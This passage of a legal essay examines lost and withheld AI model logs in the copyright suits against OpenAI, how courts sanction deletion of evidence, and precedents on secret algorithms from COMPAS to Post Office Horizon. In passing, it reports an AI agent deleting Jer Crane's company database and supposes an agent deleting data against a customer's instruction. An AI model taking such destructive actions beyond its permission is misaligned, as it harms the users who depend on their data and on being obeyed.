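In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the same appeals court confirmed that negligence no longer supports an adverse inference over lost electronic information. A man who accused police in Yonkers, New York, of excessive force sought the inference because a Taser video was missing, and he lost. The court also held that a party need only show that intent was more likely than not, rather than meet the stricter "clear and convincing" standard that some trial judges had applied. People rarely record their intent to destroy evidence, so a judge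 usually has to infer it from the timing, what survived and how plausible the explanation is.

### Disobeying an order or misleading the court

Rule 37(b) applies when a party disobeys a discovery order. The judge can treat disputed facts as proved, exclude evidence or enter judgment against the party, and must normally make the party pay the expenses its disobedience caused. News Plaintiffs cite decisions by New York judges that allow such penalties even for ordinary negligence. Judges consider how wilful the conduct was, how long it lasted, whether a lighter penalty would work and whether the party had fair warning.

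An outsider with a preservation order is therefore in a much stronger position than one who has only sent a letter. It is less clear whether a judge can use Rule 37(b) to draw an adverse inference about lost data without finding intent, since that would bypass the intent requirement added in 2015.

Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish bad faith, which the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991). Under the committee note to Rule 37(e), judges can't use this power to get around the rule's limits, but they can use it against a party that lies about data it still has.

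### What the publishers asked for in July 2026

The publishers had clashed with OpenAI over missing logs well before July. Lidgett (2026), in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*, covered the dispute in January, and in March Magistrate Judge Wang put off deciding a request for sanctions, as Bloomberg Law reported. In April the publishers questioned OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, for a second time. Their motion of July 9 asks the court to:

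1. bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million chats for any purpose;
2. find that ChatGPT's output logs show, or would have shown, that it drew on and reproduced the publishers' work in a "substantial and systematic" way;
3. bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
4. instruct the jury that these findings are binding;
5. make OpenAI pay the lawyers' fees, experts' fees and costs of getting the evidence.

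Alternatively, the publishers argue that these penalties are justified because OpenAI intended to deprive them of the logs. For the same reason, they also want the judge to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

According to the motion, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after The New York Times sued. It also allegedly destroyed nearly all its API logs and billions of chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. The Times had written to OpenAI on January 23, 2024, less than a month after suing, asking it to preserve ChatGPT's output. If OpenAI received the letter, it can hardly claim it didn't know the publishers wanted these records.

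The publishers also allege that OpenAI disobeyed the preservation order of May 13, 2025. They say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying, decided that it would be hard and took no steps. The public copy of the motion omits the crucial answers from that testimony. The claim that OpenAI took no steps is hard to reconcile with the agreement that the Southern District of New York approved in October 2025, which required OpenAI to keep the deleted chats it had already set aside. Perhaps OpenAI saved some of the chats covered by the order and missed others. In February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue about how and whether my May 13 order was complied with".

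The chats missing from the sample of 20 million could help settle whether OpenAI broke the preservation order. The publishers say that OpenAI deleted more than a million of them while the order was in force. Deleting a chat in April 2025 may have breached OpenAI's general duty to preserve evidence, but only a deletion after May 13 could have broken the order. OpenAI should be able to give a deletion date for each chat.

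Wang has already made one finding that helps the publishers. She ruled that OpenAI's objections at Monaco's first deposition "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of the company. But she wasn't sure why Monaco answered so poorly, and suggested that bad preparation or a misunderstanding of the rules might explain this.

### Project Giraffe

The accusation of concealment depends mainly on Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI effort to find and limit the reproduction of copyrighted text. OpenAI began the work in May 2022, six months before it released ChatGPT, according to the publishers' account of Monaco's testimony. By June 2023 it had collected and de-identified 78 million ChatGPT conversations. The publishers say OpenAI built tools to search its training data for their articles, remove personal details from chats and test what ChatGPT reproduced. It also created a filter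 that could block copied text.

The publishers first saw the name "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. A year later they asked OpenAI for a dataset they believed contained an analysis of copying in real chats. OpenAI's lawyer answered that their "belief was mistaken". The publishers now say this dataset included the 78 million conversations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, as saying that OpenAI "lied to the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, the public and the court".

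Monaco had told the court in May 2025 that OpenAI's infrastructure had no "mechanism that could search a large dataset of output logs" for specific content. If OpenAI had already searched the 78 million chats for the publishers' articles, this statement was at least badly misleading, because that dataset is almost four times the size of the sample the two sides spent months negotiating. But it is only about 0.13% of the more than 60 billion conversation records OpenAI stored, so Giraffe doesn't prove that the company could search its whole archive.

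The publishers had also made a more limited request, asking OpenAI to search each month's chats for their articles before compressing or deleting the chats. If the 60 billion records built up evenly over about 30 months, an average month had two billion, and Giraffe's dataset was only 4% of that. The filter may be better evidence that OpenAI could have done this. If it compared each new reply with the publishers' articles, OpenAI could probably have saved the matching replies. The public copy doesn't include enough detail about the filter to settle this, and it doesn't include the results of the Giraffe tests.

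### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the publishers were attempting an "end run around proving their case". It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions in American litigation, according to MLex. Mealey's reports that OpenAI also accused the publishers of mischaracterizing events.

OpenAI's earlier statements, which the publishers quote to attack them, suggest a more detailed defence. In February 2026 OpenAI told Wang that the Giraffe work was "trying to answer a different question" from the publishers', though a closely related one. It said it couldn't search "all its outputs for any training data". It also argued that the 78 million chats weren't a new source, because they were copies drawn from the same body of conversations as the 20 million sample. Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that the company had earlier called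 preserving chats that users wanted to delete an "unprecedented" privacy violation.

The "end run" argument is strongest against the second sanction. The publishers' highest estimate implies about 3.6 million relevant conversations, which is arguably substantial, but a binding finding that the copying was "systematic" could give the publishers more than the full logs would have. The committee warned about this danger in 2015. The amount OpenAI spent is a weaker argument, since a company can spend heavily on a production after making false statements about what it is able to search.

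OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The court could penalize both sides if both destroyed relevant records. But Wang had already found the Times's logs of that use irrelevant, and a party has no duty to preserve irrelevant evidence.

Wang asked the parties in July to propose a timetable for further briefs, and by early December 2026 she had apparently not ruled on the motion. OpenAI's public chronology of the lawsuit includes entries as late as October 30 but no sanctions ruling. Both sides in the authors' cases asked Stein in September to decide the main issues without a trial, according to the Authors Guild (2026), and OpenAI filed a similar brief against the Times. A settlement or an early decision on fair use could leave some of the accusations unresolved.

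### Whether compressed logs are lost

Deletion and compression are very different under Rule 37(e), though the publishers often group them together. OpenAI decompressed millions of chats to produce the 20-million-chat sample, so compressed chats aren't lost in the ordinary sense. The natural remedy is an order to decompress more of them, perhaps at OpenAI's expense.

Compression can still breach the duty to preserve. In 2005 a judge in the Manhattan court knew of no authority requiring a company to keep data in an accessible form. Another judge there disagreed the next year, reasoning that moving data into a less accessible form makes later discovery harder and more expensive. The second view seems better for a company that already faces a lawsuit, since otherwise it could make evidence impractical for an opponent to obtain without deleting anything. But OpenAI has an ordinary reason to compress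 tens of billions of chats, and the public papers omit the costs that would show how serious an obstacle the compression created.

### Whether deletion at a user's request shows intent

Users who delete their ChatGPT conversations normally have no interest in the publishers' lawsuit, and OpenAI had a deletion policy before anyone sued. Routine deletion in good faith counts in a company's favour, so the deletions alone are weak evidence of intent.

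The publishers therefore rely on what OpenAI said while the deletions continued. In January 2025 it told Wang that it had no existing technology to preserve only the chats that referred to the publishers' work. If the people responsible for that statement knew that Giraffe could do this, and hoped the chats would disappear before anyone read them, that would be good evidence of intent. But an organization can also make a false statement because its lawyers and engineers don't talk to each other. The publishers answer that the employee who gave five sworn statements had helped create part of the Giraffe work.

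Case law allows either conclusion. The publishers cite a Manhattan decision in which the court infers intent when only bad faith can credibly explain the loss. They also cite an opinion in which Stein, who may eventually review Wang's ruling, wrote that a judge may infer intent even if the party offers a credible explanation. Disobeying an explicit order makes the inference easier. But a company that decides compliance is too expensive may knowingly disobey without wanting to deprive its opponent of evidence. Rule 37(b) fits that situation better.

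### Proving what a deleted log contained

A claimant doesn't have to prove that a deleted log contained decisive evidence. A Manhattan ruling that the publishers quote required only that surviving evidence "plausibly suggests" the lost information could have supported the claimant's case. A stricter test would reward parties for destroying more evidence.

*Kronisch v. United States* (1998) concerned Stanley Glickman's claim that a CIA employee had put LSD in his drink in a Paris café in 1952. The agency had destroyed its files on such experiments in 1973. Glickman remembered that the man had a clubfoot, as did Sidney Gottlieb, the CIA chemist who ran the programme. The appeals court for New York held that a jury could combine this circumstantial evidence with an inference from the files' destruction, though the destruction alone would probably not have been enough.

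If a model log has been deleted, a user's screenshot, a business customer's copy or the result of an internal test might serve as evidence instead. Deleted chats that survive can also help. For example, OpenAI sampled chats from its 30-day tables on Wang's orders, but the public copy of the motion omits what they showed.

When the behaviour is rare, statistics from the surviving logs are much less helpful for estimating what the deleted logs contained. The million or so chats that OpenAI allegedly deleted from the sample would contain about 60 relevant ones, by the highest estimate of the publishers' expert. If people who reproduced articles were 20 times as likely to delete their chats, the deleted chats would contain roughly 1,200 relevant ones, as many as the expert expected in the whole sample. Nobody can tell from the surviving chats which figure is closer. Saved details about the deleted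 chats, such as whether ChatGPT fetched a web page, could narrow the range.

### The deleted book datasets

Writers suing OpenAI accuse it of destroying training data. In Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection to Discovery Order* (2025), they allege that OpenAI downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis (LibGen) and used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI deleted the books in the summer of 2022, after consulting its lawyers. It had called two of the book datasets "Books1" and "Books2" in public and "LibGen1" and "LibGen2" internally. The writers add that, by OpenAI's account, it has never deleted any other training dataset.

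In March 2024 OpenAI told the authors it had deleted the datasets "due to non-use". The authors say the datasets were in use. When they asked for more details in January 2025, OpenAI claimed attorney-client privilege over every reason for the deletion. In May it told Wang it wasn't claiming privilege over non-use as a reason. In June it withdrew the 2024 explanation, and in July it said all its reasons were privileged.

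Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived the privilege because it had disclosed one reason for the deletion while hiding the rest, kept changing its position and was defending itself by claiming good faith. She ordered it to produce its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion and to make the lawyers available for questioning. She refused to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from legal advice used to further a crime or fraud, partly because the deletion came after the alleged piracy.

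Wang found the messages "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. For half a million eligible books, the theoretical maximum would rise from $15 billion to $75 billion.

District Judge Stein told OpenAI at a hearing in January 2026 that its changing position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on February 6 he sided with the company in *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), setting aside Wang's order in its entirety, according to JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved*. "Simply put, OpenAI did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege," he wrote, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books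 deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). He also found that OpenAI had not changed its position on whether the legal advice itself was privileged.

Stein's result seems right as a matter of privilege, because a company should be able to state that it no longer used some data without exposing its lawyers' advice. But it also makes intent harder to prove, because the most revealing messages may stay secret if a company discusses every deletion with its lawyers. The authors can still ask who deleted the data, when, and whether anyone was using it, since privilege protects the advice but not the underlying facts.

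It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had a duty to preserve the datasets in 2022, about a year before authors began suing it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row* quotes the law professor Rebecca Roiphe, who said it would be "remarkable" if OpenAI's outside lawyers had recommended destruction that was "clearly spoliation". Destroying the datasets was spoliation only if OpenAI could reasonably have expected a lawsuit at the time. OpenAI consulted litigation lawyers, which suggests that it saw a legal risk, but a general worry about being sued isn't enough. If OpenAI claimed work-product protection for documents from that summer, it would have to say that it had expected litigation, which would support the authors on this point. It would not have to say this to claim attorney-client privilege.

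OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason for the deletion. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) notes that Judge William Alsup criticized Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently, so deleting them after training is consistent with his approach to fair use. Alsup's 2025 ruling can't have influenced a decision in 2022, but OpenAI may have wanted to stop holding pirated copies for similar reasons.

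The loss may matter less than it first appeared. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that OpenAI and Microsoft "do not dispute that they copied Plaintiffs' works", and the motion covers 194 of those works. The datasets could still help to show how many other books OpenAI copied. The plaintiffs had planned a separate spoliation motion before the summary judgment stage, but none seems to have become public.

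### Whether the penalties deter

A penalty deters deletion only if a developer expects to lose more by deleting a record than by keeping it. Suppose a true record would lead to $1 billion in damages, and the claimant could win only $200 million without it. If a judge catches the deletion, an adverse inference restores the $1 billion and the developer also pays $10 million in fees. With a 30% chance that this happens, deletion costs on average:

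(0.7 × $200 million) + (0.3 × $1.01 billion) = $443 million

That is less than half the cost of keeping the record. The chance of detection would have to be almost 99% before deletion stopped saving the developer money. At a 30% chance, the total cost after detection would have to be about $2.9 billion to remove the saving. An inference that only puts the claimant where they would have been with the record is therefore a weak deterrent, and awarding only lawyers' fees is a much weaker one. An inference may not even restore the full $1 billion, because the judge has to guess what the developer knows the record contains.

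A fee award of several million dollars would hardly affect a company the size of Anthropic. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) compares Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors to its $965 billion market valuation. The settlement, the largest so far in a copyright case, was about 0.16% of that valuation.

A judge can enter judgment against a developer that destroys evidence on purpose. An employee who corruptly destroys records to keep them out of a federal case can go to prison, though prosecutions over private lawsuits are rare. A lesser penalty, the adverse inference, lets jurors assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it, and it can still have a large effect at trial. In Laura Zubulake's case against UBS, the judge allowed this inference over missing emails, and the jury awarded her about $29 million.

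Penalties for deleting logs do not recover the lost information. If deleted logs would have shown that a model gave dangerous advice to thousands of people, an adverse inference might help the one person who sued win compensation. The others would still not know what had happened to them, and engineers would have no logs to use in finding the fault.

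## Earlier cases on algorithms kept secret by their owners

A developer that has kept its records may still refuse to disclose them because they are trade secrets, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Companies made the same objection for years about software used in sentencing defendants, dismissing teachers and cutting disabled people's benefits. They usually argue that disclosure would let rivals copy the product, and that the other side doesn't need to examine the software because it can test the results. US law doesn't give trade secrets absolute protection in a lawsuit. A judge can order disclosure under a protective order, so most of the argument is about whether the other side needs the information.

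The people who challenged these systems sought explanations, code or records, and the judgments sometimes fail to distinguish them. An explanation describes how a system turns inputs into results. The code is the set of instructions the computer follows. A record, such as a model log, shows what went in and what came out on one occasion, and which version was running. The trade-secret objection is much stronger against code than against records, because a competitor could copy very little from one driver's breath readings.

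### Criminal defendants

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation partly because COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, had rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. Northpointe would not disclose how the program weighted each factor.

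In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether Loomis had been able to refute, supplement or explain the information used against him, and held that he had. He could see his COMPAS scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and he could point out mistakes. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores as long as they did not treat them as decisive. It also required written warnings that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

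This reasoning is weak. Loomis could correct a wrong arrest count, but he couldn't find out how much weight the program gave it or whether that was too much. A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. The court made a stronger point when it noted that the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

In New Jersey, twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. Draeger at first refused to show its source code, so the retired judge who heard the evidence had to rely on black-box testing, which checks whether the machine reports the right number for samples with a known alcohol level. He found the machine reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and in *State v. Chun* (2007) the New Jersey Supreme Court sent it back so that the drivers could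 have the code analyzed at their own expense.

The analysis found one fault that could produce a wrong result, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The Alcotest takes two readings from each breath, one with infrared light and one with a fuel cell. If the results from the first two breaths differ too much, the machine requires a third breath, which brings the total to six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four. The overflow altered the second breath's fuel-cell reading, and if that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

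Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver's readings are as follows:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Second | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.082 | 0.083 |

The first breath is too far from the others to count. The machine should use the lowest remaining reading, 0.079, drop the last digit and report 0.07. With the fault, it instead uses 0.081 and reports 0.08, New Jersey's legal limit.

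The court did not throw out the affected tests, because each printout listed all six readings correctly and a formula could recover the right result from them. Although the fault was found in the code, the state needed these printouts to correct past cases.

Reading the code was not a complete check either. Both independent reviewers missed a routine that adjusts the results for ageing fuel cells, which became known only when Draeger's own programmer described it. An expert for Draeger identified the memory fault. The drivers' expert counted thousands of programming errors, but the court found that most were only matters of style or theory.

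The court held that the Alcotest was reliable if the state corrected the fault, printed the software version on every report, gave each defendant 12 documents about the test and the machine, and built a database of results. Defendants later complained that the state had not met these conditions, but the court rejected their challenge, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

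Corey Pickett's case concerned software whose results are harder to test. Police arrested Pickett after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Some of the DNA samples from the guns and a ski mask were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and the mask. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable they are if an unrelated person did.

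Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code under supervision. The expert could take only handwritten notes, and a breach of the terms would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division rejected these terms. It required a defendant to show a particular need for the code. In deciding this, judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; whether a protective order can safeguard the company's property; and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this test, so the court ordered disclosure of the code and its development documents, including bug reports, test documents and change logs.

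The court's best reason was that a likelihood ratio, such as one for a swab from a gun, has no true value to check it against, whereas a laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample. The published evidence for TrueAllele was also limited. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and the version used in Pickett's case was newer than all the validation studies, according to Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice.

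Eighteen other courts had refused to order access to TrueAllele's code, and the prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider. According to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, they argued that experts usually discover software faults by testing and only then find them in the code. Perlin told the magazine, "Lawyers read, scientists test." The court had conceded that the errors in a rival program, STRmix, were first found by testing. STRmix (2021) published a four-page response to what it called incorrect comments made in the case about its software.

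But the court considered code review crucial in the case of a third program, New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, which omitted some DNA data from its calculation without notifying users. Pickett's expert wanted to run TrueAllele's code as well as read it, so reading and testing were not strictly alternatives. The court did not find any fault in TrueAllele.

### People who challenge a government decision

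The US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, and a public school teacher's contract can count as property. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. The district aimed to retain at most 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS withheld its equations and code even from the district.

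The teachers' union sued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a magistrate judge asked whether teachers knew enough to show that a score was wrong. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

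Each teacher's score also depended on every other teacher's. The district had told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis and the other scores might change. A tiny error could change a teacher's category, since a teacher with -2.01 on the district's index fell into a lower category than one with -1.99.

The judge relied on a 1982 appeals court decision about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. By the time they wanted their own test, the samples no longer existed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had questioned its director, but the court held that this was not enough without the samples. Of these precedents, this one is closest to a dispute over a model log, because a developer's account of how its model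 generally behaves is like the description of the laboratory's methods, and the log of the disputed conversation is like the urine sample.

Even so, the judge did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that when a public agency uses a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The ruling allowed the due process claim to continue without deciding it, and the district won on the teachers' other claims. The two sides then settled. According to the AFT, the Houston teachers' national union, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores. It did not give teachers a way to check their old scores.

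In Idaho, due process did lead to disclosure of the system. The state's health department used a program to set yearly Medicaid budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who lived outside institutions. People whose budgets were cut said the department had called its method a secret. The program was essentially a spreadsheet. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, and made similar adjustments for her other needs.

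Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts because the department's notices did not explain them. An injunction whose terms both sides accepted also required the department to let people copy specified documents it had used to calculate their budgets.

In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described serious problems that the lawsuit had revealed in the program's data. The department started with 3,512 records and discarded about 37% of them as plainly wrong. About 30% of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. Someone who examined only the code would have missed these problems, which would produce bad budgets even if the code were flawless.

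Winmill held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered more safeguards, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The ACLU's lawyers represented the plaintiffs.

The department later considered a different assessment tool, whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients read the manual, and asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho for permission to enforce that ban. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused in August 2023 (*K.W. by D.W. v. Armstrong*, 2023). Dale held that keeping the manual from recipients throughout the process, and especially during appeals, "defies logic" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho, 2023).

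Due process binds only governments, so a teacher at a private school or a customer whose bank used the same kind of software could not have brought either case.

### Drivers and a phone customer in Europe

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies to private companies. It lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this right to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

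Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. It said employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, so the right applied. The companies also argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets and help drivers cheat, but the court was not persuaded that this justified withholding so much. The companies had to disclose the main factors behind the decisions, in enough detail for drivers to check them, but not their code. Ola also had to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it assigned to drivers.

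In October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam found that, despite the order the drivers had won, Uber had still not given two of them an adequate explanation, and imposed penalties of €584,000.

The EU's Court of Justice set an EU-wide standard in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet would not properly explain the assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Dun & Bradstreet might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

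If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled out Austria's approach of generally denying access whenever a trade secret was involved. Outside review is a sensible way to handle model logs too, since someone other than the developer would look at a log before deciding whether it was secret.

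Only the person a decision is about has this right. It would not have helped Jer Crane's company when an agent deleted its database, because the GDPR protects people rather than companies, and the deletion was not a decision about a person. A company can avoid the duty to explain by giving an employee real influence over each decision, although people can still ask for a copy of their personal data.

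### Job applicants in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person had read the application, but it can't show whether the software rejected him or why.

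A federal judge in California let the main claims proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent for the employers. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its HiredScore screening features. The list helps identify people who may have been affected, but it doesn't include the software's code, its method of ranking applicants or any applicant's score.

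Mobley may not need Workday's code. Under US law, applicants can challenge a hiring practice that disproportionately rejects older people, even if nobody intended it, unless the employer has a good enough reason. To measure the disparity, they need the results and ages of many applicants, along with the software settings each employer used. Workday's trade secrets have little bearing on that calculation. The harder problem is probably that these records are spread across many employers.

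### Which reasoning works for a large model

The cases opened different parts of each system:

| Case | Explanation | Code | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | General description only | No | Scores and 21 answers |
| *Chun* | Yes | Yes | All breath readings, plus documents about the machine |
| *Pickett* | Method already published | Yes, with bug reports and change logs | Case file and logs of the analysis, within the request the court approved |
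| *Houston* | General description only | Limited access for the union's expert | Score and list of students, without the other test results behind it |
| *K.W.* | Yes | No separate order, but the budget form showed each sum | Needs assessment and budget documents |
| Uber and Ola | Main factors | No | Some personal data |
| *Dun & Bradstreet* | Procedure and principles actually applied | No | Not the main issue |
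| *Mobley*, by July 2025 | No | No | List of customers only |

The argument in *Pickett* for disclosing source code mostly fails for a large language model. Programmers wrote the steps that TrueAllele follows to turn DNA data into a number, so an expert can compare those steps with the published method. The code that runs a language model mainly multiplies and adds numbers, and it could be identical for a harmless model and a dangerous one. The model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, and nobody can read them as a list of instructions. The weights are also a far more valuable secret than a log, because anyone who has them can run the model.

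Some of the surrounding code would still be worth reading. The filters, and the programs that shorten long conversations or pass commands to other software, are ordinary code that could easily contain a mistake like the Alcotest's. Suppose an agent deletes something after a customer told it not to. The model may have disregarded the instruction, or another program may have cut it to save space before the model received the text. A log of the full input would show which happened, and reading the code could then show why.

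*Loomis* is an even worse guide for AI models than it was for COMPAS, because a user can confirm what the prompt said but usually can't see the developer's instructions to the model, and can't tell which part of the input led to the reply.

The black-box testing in *Chun* also has to change for language models. The Alcotest measures one quantity, so a few known samples cover most of its range. A language model accepts any text and may respond differently to the same prompt. Testers can estimate how often it produces dangerous advice, but even thousands of good answers do not show what output one user received in a particular conversation.

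A court's findings about one version of a program may not hold for the next. The New Jersey Supreme Court took more than two years to settle the reliability of one version of the Alcotest's software. When the state replaced the machine with a newer model, defendants challenged that one too, although the court eventually dismissed the litigation. AI developers can release several models in two years, so a court that examined each one as thoroughly would fall behind.

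The developer of a large model can only partly provide the kind of explanation required in *Dun & Bradstreet*. It can say what data and instructions the model received. It often can't say why the model preferred one answer, but it can test how different data would have changed the result. If a model rejected a 55-year-old's loan application, the developer could rerun the application many times with the age changed to 35 and compare the answers. To do this, the developer must have kept the original input and the same version of the model.

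The reasoning about the air traffic controllers' samples therefore applies best to a large model, because it concerns the evidence from one event and doesn't depend on anyone understanding the machine. But the controllers had a constitutional right against a government agency, whereas someone suing OpenAI or Anthropic has to rely on ordinary discovery.

Trade secrets should seldom prevent disclosure of a single log, though reasoning traces are a harder case. Developers often hide them partly because a competitor could use them to train its own model. The few traces from one incident would help little with that, but millions could be valuable, so the trade secret objection is stronger when an outsider asks for a large sample.

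## Post Office Horizon and Tesla Autopilot: when system records surfaced late

Northpointe and Cybergenetics refused to disclose their code but never denied having it. Outsiders have a harder task when a company says it can't produce the records. Britain's Post Office told a court that a log of software faults was outside its control, and Tesla said it did not have the data from a fatal crash in Florida. Both statements were wrong, and both cases changed once outsiders obtained the records.

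### What Horizon recorded and who could see it

In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, a sales and accounting system run by Fujitsu, across its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster who ran it. Sub-postmasters could not record a dispute in the system. They could only ring a helpline, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls they challenged as undisputed debts. It also prosecuted many of them itself. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

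Fujitsu held the records that could have been used to test these accusations. Its audit data captured every keystroke in a branch. Its engineers wrote fault reports, known as PEAKs, and summarized their findings in a Known Error Log. The Post Office had a contractual right to all these records. Sub-postmasters could see only their own transaction logs, and only for 42 days, later 60. They could also print out their transactions, but one day's printout from a busy branch could be as long as a courtroom, according to the Post Office's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, published by the Post Office Inquiry.

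The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes how the Post Office handled Horizon data in the prosecutions of Seema Misra and Josephine Hamilton. When Misra's lawyers requested data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost, because the contract with Fujitsu limited the number of requests each year. After a jury convicted her, a senior Post Office lawyer hoped the case would stop others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". In Hamilton's case, the Post Office collected the audit data, but nobody checked it for software faults or signs of theft. The Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of £36,644.89, after the Post Office told her it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

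### The presumption that computers are reliable

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer's output out of evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office wanted the rule repealed because a prosecution could fail on a technical requirement. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. English courts now presume that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant can show that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

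Sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but the best evidence was in records that the Post Office did not disclose. The Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which a defendant had received a PEAK or the Known Error Log.

Section 69 might not have protected the defendants. Prosecutors could have satisfied it with a statement from Fujitsu, and in several cases a Fujitsu engineer did state that Horizon "will accurately record all data that is submitted to it". In 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that this engineer had known of at least two bugs and had not mentioned them. Still, the rule would have required prosecutors to address Horizon's reliability in every case, including those where the defendant did not know that Horizon could be wrong.

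### How the error log came out

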